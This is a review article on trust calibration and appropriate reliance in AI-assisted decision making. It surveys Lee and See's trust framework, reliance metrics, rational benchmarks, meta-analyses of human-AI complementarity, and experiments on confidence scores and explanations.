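# Appropriate Reliance and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Decision Making

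## Trust, reliance and calibration in Lee and See's account

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors, police forces and investors all use some software this way. Leaving the decision to a person makes sense because models make mistakes and the person may know something the model does not. The arrangement helps only if the person follows the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

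People often fail to rely on AI appropriately, and researchers in human-computer interaction and machine learning study why and what helps. Much of their vocabulary is older than modern AI and comes from work on pilots, ship crews and plant operators. The central text is *Trust in automation* (2004), a review in the journal *Human Factors* by John Lee and Katrina See, engineering researchers at the University of Iowa.

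### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See began with accidents in which people relied too much on automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and by Lee and See's account the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted their autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the plane into a crash. The opposite failure occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

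The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called these failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions no longer hold, as on the *Royal Majesty*. Disuse is rejecting automation that could do the job, as in the paper mills. Both terms describe how people treat a machine, while later researchers use overreliance and underreliance to describe what a person does with a single piece of advice.

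### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See explain both failures in terms of trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability matters because someone with nothing to lose has no need to trust. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting a recommendation.

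Earlier writers had not distinguished trust from reliance. Some defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to be vulnerable, and others as the state of being at risk. Lee and See separated these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a plant operator has watched an automatic pump controller run for a week without a fault (belief). She feels she can count on it (attitude, which is trust). She plans to leave the pump to it during the next shift (intention), and when the shift starts, she switches the controller on (behaviour).

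Workload, perceived risk, the effort of setting up the automation and confidence in one's own skill combine with trust to form the intention to rely on automation. A shortage of time can then prevent someone from acting on that intention. For example, an operator who trusts a pump's automatic controller and intends to use it may still run the pump by hand. Lee and See therefore refused to define trust as a behaviour, because doing so would attribute the effects of workload or time pressure to trust.

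Trust rests on beliefs about what the automation has done so far, how it works, and why its designers built it. An operator's behaviour also affects these beliefs. If she never uses an automatic controller, she may learn little about it, so her trust has little chance to grow. Lee and See thought this feedback could explain why small differences in initial trust sometimes lead one operator to use fully automatic control and another fully manual control.

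### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a system's capability varies between excellent and poor but the user's trust barely changes, resolution is low.

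Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a pilot may trust one mode of the autopilot and doubt another. With high temporal specificity, the pilot's trust changes with the system's capability from moment to moment, for instance when the weather changes, and doesn't depend only on its long-run record.

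Calibration on average is not enough, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A person working alone is right in 75% of each kind.

| Policy | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Person always follows the AI | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Person follows the AI on easy cases only | 95% | 75% | 85% |

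Someone whose trust in the AI matches its average accuracy of 77.5% is perfectly calibrated overall. Because that figure is higher than her own 75%, she always follows the advice and scores 77.5%. Someone who can tell the easy cases from the hard ones scores 85%. Lacking this resolution therefore lowers accuracy by 7.5 points, even when average calibration is perfect.

The gain depends on the person being better than the AI in some cases. If she were right in only 55% of the hard cases, following the AI only on easy cases would give 75% accuracy, and she would do better to follow it always. Even perfect resolution would then not improve her decisions.

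### The founding argument and its first premise

Put as premises, the argument that launched the program goes like this:

1. Trust guides reliance. People tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they do not.
2. Trust that does not match capability causes misuse when it is too high and disuse when it is too low.
3. So matching trust to capability should produce appropriate reliance.

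Lee and See therefore advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They recommended showing a system's past performance and how it varies with the situation, and making the system's workings easier to understand. They also allowed that a simpler, less capable machine might sometimes be the better choice if people could judge it more accurately.

Early evidence for the first premise was good. In a process-control experiment, Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. Lee and See also cite a time-series model in which trust falls and recovers gradually after a fault. The model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

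Later evidence gives less support to this account. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and found that the correlation between the two across people was on average quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Each person's reliance could still rise and fall with their own trust. But in another experiment, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the researchers made the automation better or worse during the session, and people's dependence on it changed accordingly, but their trust ratings did not. Participants had to answer before they saw the advice, and the researchers suspect that this changed how they regarded it.

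People can rely more on a source they trust less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science who thought AI was less competent than their teaching assistants but used it more, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One student called it "terrible at math" but still relied on it at two in the morning. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show a motive for reliance that more accurate trust would not change.

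### Does calibrating trust improve decisions?

The most direct way to give trust some resolution is to show a confidence score, the AI's stated probability that its recommendation is correct, next to each piece of advice. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 online workers, who judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight census facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice rounds, each worker judged 40 people, with equal numbers from five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. The worker guessed first, then saw information from the AI, which included confidence scores for half the workers, and then chose whose answer to submit. Workers won 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 for a wrong one. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and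 the AI 75%.

When shown the AI's confidence scores, workers switched to its answer much more often if it was above 80% confident, as Lee and See would have hoped, whereas without the scores they switched at about the same rate whatever its confidence. However, their final decisions were no more accurate with the scores than without them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people and the AI finding the same cases hard. When the AI was confident, the worker had usually reached the same answer already, so following the AI gained little. When the AI was unsure, the worker's own guess was no better, since workers were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, like the person who gets only 55% of the hard cases right. The researchers had tried to give some workers an advantage by withholding marital status from the AI and telling those workers that it lacked this information, but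 this lowered the AI's accuracy by only about one point. With 36 people on each side of the main comparison, the study could also have missed a small benefit of confidence scores.

A later experiment on the same task had similar results. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) found with 94 people that confidence scores reduced overreliance, increased underreliance and did not change accuracy. Explanations, the other obvious remedy, did not improve calibration in a small follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, and in some other studies they have increased acceptance of wrong advice.

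Another approach is to tell people in advance where a system fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 UK adults, using a model that classifies skin lesions. Each participant first received one of five introductions. One contained no examples, and three contained examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth contained both and also demonstrated that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion. Participants then saw 15 cases, each with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a heat map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. After each case, they rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with measures of the model's actual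 performance.

The warning had little effect. People who saw it differed from those who saw no examples in their case-by-case ratings, but not consistently across the benchmarks. The two groups did not differ on a general trust questionnaire after adjustment for differences such as a general tendency to trust. Unexpectedly, the warned group's trust ratings were about six points out of 100 higher. The warned group also did not differ significantly from the group that had both kinds of example but no demonstration, which is the comparison that isolates the warning's effect.

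The set of 15 cases a participant saw explained about 31% of the variance in how far trust ratings lay from the benchmarks, and the introductions added about 3%. Part of that difference arises because most of the benchmarks came from those same 15 cases, so they would have differed between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variance in the raw trust ratings. Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that calibration improved with experience, although their statistical model of calibration over time did not give usable estimates.

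Two features of this study limit what it can show about the founding argument. Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were highly correlated (.87 to .93), so it is unclear whether people had an attitude of trust separate from their judgments of trustworthiness and accuracy. Participants also never had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the study did not measure reliance.

### The October 2026 critique

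In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) write that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people agree with the AI and follow it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, measured "trust" by switching and agreement because they distrusted questionnaires as a guide to behaviour, with some reason. In Lee and See's terms, switching and agreement are measures of reliance.

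This is a serious problem for the founding argument, which is a causal claim about how trust, an attitude, affects reliance, a behaviour. An experiment can test that claim only if it measures both, but Zhang and colleagues recorded only behaviour and Ventura and colleagues recorded only ratings. The finding that better-targeted reliance failed to raise accuracy still stands, but it provides little evidence about trust.

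Benk and Sokol's larger objection is that calibration only suits what they call small-world problems, which have known correct answers, a stable benchmark and a fixed set of options. Their counterexample is a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI correctly recommends the shorter path, and the hiker follows it, finds no shelter, slips and injures her head. She relied on correct advice, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about. In large-world problems like this one, much of the difficulty lies in working out the goals and options, and accepting or rejecting a recommendation is only a small part of the decision.

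Benk and Sokol grant that calibration is useful for small-world problems. Income prediction and lesion classification are such problems, at least as the experimenters set them up, so the scope objection doesn't invalidate the results above but limits how far they generalize. The alternative is to judge a decision by how well the person went about it, but Benk and Sokol admit that this is difficult too, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success.

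### The reply open to Lee and See

Lee and See can answer much of this criticism because they wrote that "trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance." They expected trust to influence reliance mainly when a system is too complex, or a situation too uncertain, for people to weigh every option. Their view is consistent with students using a chatbot at night despite distrusting it, and with a low correlation between trust and reliance across people whose workloads and skills differ.

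However, the reply weakens the conclusion. If trust is one of several causes of reliance, matching trust to the automation's capability cannot by itself produce appropriate reliance. The conclusion is then only that calibration helps when the other causes also favor appropriate reliance.

Self-confidence is the factor that most often prevents well-calibrated trust from leading to appropriate reliance. Lee and See report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust lean towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence lean towards the automation. In the worked example, a person might know the AI's exact accuracy, 95% in easy cases and 60% in hard ones, but believe that her own is 97% in both. She would never follow the advice and would score 75%. Her trust would be perfect in both calibration and resolution, but it would not improve her score.

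Ma and colleagues found that, among 94 participants, those whose confidence in their own answers was further from their real accuracy tended to show more underreliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more overreliance (0.34). In a later experiment with 117 people, some first went through a feedback session that gave them the right answers and told them when they had been too sure or not sure enough. Underreliance fell and performance improved, but overreliance did not fall. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the task, since people who have seen more right answers should get better at guessing incomes, and Ma and colleagues point out that both reliance measures depend partly on a person's own skill.

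Lee later observed, in *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023), that much research had focused on calibrating trust, and argued that more capable automation and flatter organizations call for a reframing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who study AI advice, reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, so researchers have to look at people's decisions.

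## What counts as appropriate reliance and how it is measured

To score people's decisions, researchers need a rule for which ones count as failures of reliance. The most familiar rule uses only the AI's advice and the person's final answer:

- Overreliance = wrong advice the person accepts ÷ all wrong advice
- Underreliance = right advice the person rejects ÷ all right advice

Someone who accepts 6 of 10 wrong AI recommendations has an overreliance rate of 60%. But this rate doesn't show whether the AI misled them or they would have made the same mistakes alone.

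### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by asking people for an answer before the advice as well as after it. They took the procedure from research on human advisers. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. Schemmer and colleagues dropped the four in which the person already agrees with the AI, because if she then keeps her answer, nobody can observe whether she relied on the AI or on herself. The other four give two ratios:

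- Relative AI reliance = initially wrong answers the person corrects after right advice ÷ all initially wrong answers that met right advice
- Relative self-reliance = initially right answers the person keeps after wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that met wrong advice

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI that is right in 80.

| AI's advice | Person's first answer | Cases | Final answer right |
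|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |

Her underreliance is 6/80, or 7.5%. Her overreliance is 11/20, or 55%, which is high mainly because in 8 of those 11 cases she had made the AI's mistake before seeing its advice. When the AI was wrong, its advice led her to abandon only 3 of her 12 right answers. Her relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 70%, and her relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 75%. She scores 72% alone, the AI scores 80%, and together they score 83%.

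Now suppose she and the AI share more of their mistakes, so that her first answer is right in only 4 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, and she keeps that answer in 3 of them. Both ratios stay the same because she treats advice as before, but her overreliance rises to 17/20, or 85%, and the joint score falls to 77%, below the AI's 80%. So the ratios describe her behaviour better than the older formula does, but they cannot be used alone to determine whether she and the AI achieve complementary performance.

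Performance is complementary when a person with AI advice scores higher than both the person alone and the AI alone. In the original example, the person beats her own score because the advice corrected 14 of her answers and made 3 right ones wrong. She beats the AI's score because she kept 9 right answers against wrong advice and rejected right advice only 6 times. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive formal conditions for complementary performance and likewise find that it depends on the person and the AI correcting each other's errors.

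Schemmer and colleagues go further and define appropriate reliance as any pair of ratios that produces complementary performance. They tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, using 16 reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Without explanations, people corrected 30% of their correctable errors and kept 72% of the right answers that the AI contradicted. When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgment, people corrected 39% of their correctable errors, a barely significant increase, and the share of right answers they kept hardly changed. Advice did not significantly improve accuracy in either group, so neither group's reliance was appropriate by this definition.

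The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning that people accepted more good advice but also gave up more of their own correct answers.

### Measures and samples in use

Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use the older approach, ten use Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, and two use a scheme by Federico Cabitza and colleagues that labels all eight outcomes. They also use different terms for the same behavior. When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's correct advice, Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance," while Cabitza and colleagues call it "beneficial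 over-reliance."

Thirteen of the experiments report overreliance, but only eight report underreliance. At least five therefore report overreliance without underreliance, and in those a design that merely made people suspicious of all advice could be mistaken for a success.

Other researchers measure only how far people follow advice, regardless of whether the advice is good. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two such measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

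Some researchers instead combine acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice into one score. If an AI is right more often than it is wrong, following it more will raise this score even when people are no better at spotting its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

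Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, often on tasks unrelated to anything they knew, and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not carry over to a radiologist who has worked with the same system for a year.

### A sensible policy can score 100% overreliance

Suppose someone who knows nothing about a subject always follows an AI that is right 99% of the time. Over 1,000 yes-or-no questions, she gets 990 right but accepts all 10 wrong recommendations, so her overreliance is 100%. Rejecting a tenth of the advice at random would lower her overreliance to about 90%, but it would also lower her accuracy from 99% to about 89%. The newer ratios have the same problem. If she had guessed before seeing the advice, she would have been right by luck on about half of the AI's errors and then switched to the AI's answer every time, so her relative self-reliance would be zero.

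*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls measures of this kind outcome-graded. It gives the example of two loan applications with the same details and the same advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. An outcome-graded measure counts following the advice as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two applications apart.

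Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which a person should accept advice when she can expect the AI to do better than she would. If she bases that expectation only on the two track records, she will always make the same choice between her own judgment and the AI's, so she can never outperform the better of the two. She may outperform both if she can also use details of the case, as experienced photographers do when they trust a camera's automatic exposure in general but override it in snow.

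Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this. They write that people who cannot detect an AI's errors should always follow the AI when it is better on average. They therefore restrict their measure to tasks where many of the errors have a recognizable pattern. Applying that restriction requires knowing which errors a person could have recognized, and the two ratios do not show this.

### Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark

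Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the strategic view into a measurement. They compare the real person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. The calculation uses four payoffs:

- The baseline is what someone would earn by always following the better of the two, whether person or AI.
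- The benchmark is what the rational decision-maker would earn.
- The constrained benchmark is the most anyone could earn while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did when the two disagreed.
- The actual payoff is what the person earned.

The gap between benchmark and baseline is the most that combining the two could add. Guo and colleagues express the person's losses as shares of that gap:

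- Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)
- Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual payoff) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose that in the 100-case example each right answer earns one point, and the cases hold enough clues to show who is right whenever the person and the AI disagree. The baseline is 80. The two disagree in 32 cases, and the rational decision-maker follows the AI in the 20 where it is right, which gives a benchmark of 92. The real person followed the AI in 17 of the 32. She would have scored 89 if the AI had been right in all 17, but she scored 83. Measured against the 12 points between baseline and benchmark, her reliance loss is 3/12, or 25%, and her discrimination loss is 6/12, or 50%. She followed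 the AI slightly too seldom, although the older formula gives her an overreliance of 55%.

The novice with the 99% accurate AI loses nothing by following it every time, because a rational decision-maker who knew as little as she does would do the same.

The benchmark is the weak point, because researchers rarely know how well the information in a case predicts its outcome. If the information in the example were less predictive, the benchmark would be lower than 92 and the person would look better. Guo and colleagues' main analyses use an upper bound that assumes every outcome could have been predicted from the case, which overstates what was achievable. They report that their conclusions also held under a more cautious estimate.

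They then reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so participants had almost no chance of beating the AI whatever they did. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was about as accurate as its users. People followed it somewhat too often but lost little by doing so. Most of their loss came from following it in the wrong cases, which is a failure of resolution.

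The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the advice from the start. This makes Schemmer and colleagues' ratios harder to interpret, because asking for a first answer seems to change the behaviour they measure.

### Overlapping evidence and the value of calibrating trust

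Whether a person can add anything to an AI's judgement also depends on how much of their evidence is the same. Kong, Lyu and colleagues modelled this in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (November 2026). In their model, the person and the AI each have a set of clues about a yes-or-no question. Each adds up their clues into a log-likelihood ratio, a number that is positive if the evidence favours yes and negative if it favours no. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

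An ideal reasoner would allow for the overlap when adding the two numbers. Someone who ignores it, which economists call correlation neglect, counts the shared clues twice. She computes

her evidence + β × the AI's evidence

and answers yes if the total is positive. Kong and colleagues call β trust, with 1 meaning full weight. In Lee and See's terms it is closer to reliance.

In this model, an AI makes the person less accurate than she is alone if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI's capability, meaning the total strength of its clues, is less than (β + 2λ − 2)/β times hers. With 90% overlap (λ = 0.9) and full weight (β = 1), any AI with less than 80% of her capability makes her less accurate. If she gives it half weight, the threshold drops to 60%, so some undertrust protects her from double counting. The harm can be slight. By the model's formula, a person who is right 76.0% of the time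 alone falls to 75.3% if she gives full weight to an AI half as capable with 90% overlap. Once the AI is capable enough, it is more accurate alone than with her, whereas an ideal reasoner never does worse than the better of the two.

Kong and colleagues fitted the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They used 2,199 answers from 315 workers who had first answered alone. AI help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, but the workers gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the ideal weight.

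Kong and colleagues simulated better-calibrated workers to find out how much could be gained by correcting this heavy undertrust. Wherever a worker and the AI disagreed, the simulation replaced the worker's final choice with whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
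| Workers with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Simulated calibrated workers | 87.7% | 78.1% |

Calibration gained 2.6 points with GPT-4o but still did not beat GPT-4o alone. With Llama it lost 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because the real workers could read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning, while the simulated rule could not. The gain with GPT-4o was small partly because a low weight changes an answer only when the worker and GPT-4o disagree, and workers already sided with GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, compared with 92% for the rule. The rule also used the AI's record over as many as 50 attempts at the same question, which no user has.

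ChatBench provides little evidence about double counting. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and at the workers' level of trust the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 86%. The data also contradict the assumption that workers ignore overlap completely. The estimates support the claim that people underweight a good AI, but the more surprising prediction, that a weak AI can harm people by repeating what they know, still needs to be tested.

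### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

For several years the standard answer came from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The first comparison may be more useful where a law requires a person to decide, but the second matters more to anyone free to choose who decides, and it favours leaving the decision to whichever does better alone.

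The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. On bird pictures, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

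Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A much stronger AI is also hard to improve on because it leaves people few errors to correct. If the AI is right and the person wrong in 40 cases out of 100, and the reverse is true in 4, the person must accept more than 90% of the correct advice that contradicts them to beat the AI, even if they reject all the wrong advice. Campagner and colleagues describe a related "dominance trap" in their analysis of seven clinical studies, where a strong AI advantage can weaken people's habit of correcting it.

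Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update published by the same researchers in October 2026, covers only generative AI. AI agents find the studies, extract the results and repeat the analysis as new work appears. The update includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. The results follow the same pattern as the 2024 analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

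The estimate of the shortfall uses only 171 of the effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Both analyses also use the higher of two noisy scores as the standard, which makes it somewhat too high. The researchers checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the results from two nearly separate sets of studies agree, so better models alone have not made complementary performance the normal result.

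Experimental design may be part of the reason. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had a condition where people learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people have little chance to discover where the AI fails. When explanations were provided, human–AI teams without feedback did worse than the better of the human or AI alone (g = −0.31), while teams with feedback tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the second estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its margin of error includes zero. None of the 74 papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

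## When explanations reduce overreliance and when they increase it

Designers often try to improve people's reliance on an AI by having it give reasons for its advice. The argument for doing so is simple:

1. People read the explanation.
2. When the advice is wrong, the explanation has a visible flaw.
3. People who see the flaw reject the advice.
4. So explanations reduce overreliance.

Early experiments seemed to support this, because people scored higher when the AI explained itself. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) pointed out that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone, the AI scored 87%, and people with the AI scored 75%. People could raise their scores just by agreeing with the AI more often.

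### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by making the AI about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For LSAT questions, it was an argument of at most two sentences. Workers who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by always following the AI.

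On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's advice and confidence score. This was complementary performance, because they also outscored the AI working alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. On book reviews and LSAT questions, adding explanations also did not improve on showing the advice and confidence score.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer left people's average accuracy about the same. People accepted more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so they became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled because the AI was no more accurate than the people using it.

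Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers learned to rely on the AI less because its mistakes were obvious, since most people working alone got those reviews right. In a sample of workers' descriptions, 30% of those judging books said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. If this is correct, people most easily saw the flaw in an explanation when they hardly needed the AI.

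The same descriptions give reason to doubt that people read explanations to check advice. Among workers who had explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 9% used the highlights to skim the review faster. These figures are probably too low, since people may not write down everything they do, but they fit the view of Zana Buçinca and colleagues that people do not engage with explanations unless something prompts them.

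Reading the explanations more closely might not have helped much anyway. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option in the same tone as the arguments for the right ones, so the case for wrong advice also sounded reasonable. Highlights can also mislead. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, highlighting the praise points the reader to the wrong answer, even though the praise is really there.

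Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance with adaptive explanations. When the AI's confidence was high, it explained only its own answer, but when confidence was low, it also highlighted the evidence for the alternative. In each set of 50 reviews, this rule flagged seven of the AI's eight errors, but it also flagged 18 reviews that the AI had classified correctly, where doubting the AI could only lower accuracy. Workers agreed with the AI less often on the flagged reviews, but their accuracy was not significantly higher than with confidence scores alone. Replacing the AI's highlights with phrases chosen by a person didn't help either.

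### Verification cost

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people decide whether to check an AI's advice by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

Suppose a right answer pays 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting all its advice earns an average of 40 cents per question. If checking always leads to the right answer, it earns 50 cents, so it is worthwhile only if the person values the effort at less than 10 cents. If a right answer pays 1 cent, checking adds only a fifth of a cent. Checking also adds less when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking adds only half a cent, even when a right answer pays 50 cents.

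Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and whenever the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. In the hardest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the highlighted path accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw only the recommendation. In easy mazes, 10 by 10, the path made no detectable difference. The researchers had predicted this because solving an easy maze took little more effort than checking the path. They had also predicted a benefit in medium mazes, 25 by 25, but found none. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough, which is possible, but the theory had no predefined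 threshold for how hard a maze had to be.

The second experiment gave some people the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"). In medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong advice than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as much as people who had no explanation. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because both formats contained the same information and differed mainly in the work needed to use it.

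The third experiment made errors easier to notice by turning the rest of the path blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. This supports the premise that people reject advice once they see it is wrong. However, only 15 people saw the blue paths, and each received three wrong recommendations, for a total of 45 decisions. Even if these decisions were independent, a true overreliance rate of 6% would produce no acceptances about one time in sixteen. The design would also be hard to use in practice, because software that could detect its own errors could avoid recommending them in the first place.

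A fourth experiment, with 114 people, varied the benefit of checking by paying participants $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted less wrong advice when the bonus was higher. Highlighting the path, which made checking easier, had a larger effect than raising the bonus (2.47 versus 0.93 on the scale of the statistical model).

The last experiment tried to measure how much people valued explanations. Participants chose repeatedly between a maze with only a recommendation, for 100 credits, and a maze that also had an explanation, for fewer credits. The second amount changed after each choice until it approached the point where participants had no preference. They would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This fits the theory,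 but the first experiment found no reduction in overreliance in medium mazes, so participants may have given up credits to save time rather than to catch errors.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same theory to explain Bansal and colleagues' results, suggesting that the reviews were too easy to need an explanation and the LSAT arguments were too hard to check. This could be why the explanations did not help, but it does not account for why they made people accept more wrong advice. Written directions in the mazes were also laborious to check, but they left overreliance roughly unchanged. The results probably differ because an argument can convince someone on first reading, while a list of turns isn't convincing until someone traces it.

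### Explanations that allow a check

The mazes were also unusual in that checking the explanation always showed whether the AI's answer was right. A valid path proves that an exit is right, and in these experiments a path through a wall always meant that the exit was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems do not provide the "perfect" explanations they used. Highlighted words in a review or a list of influential facts about a loan applicant do not let people check the AI's answer in this way.

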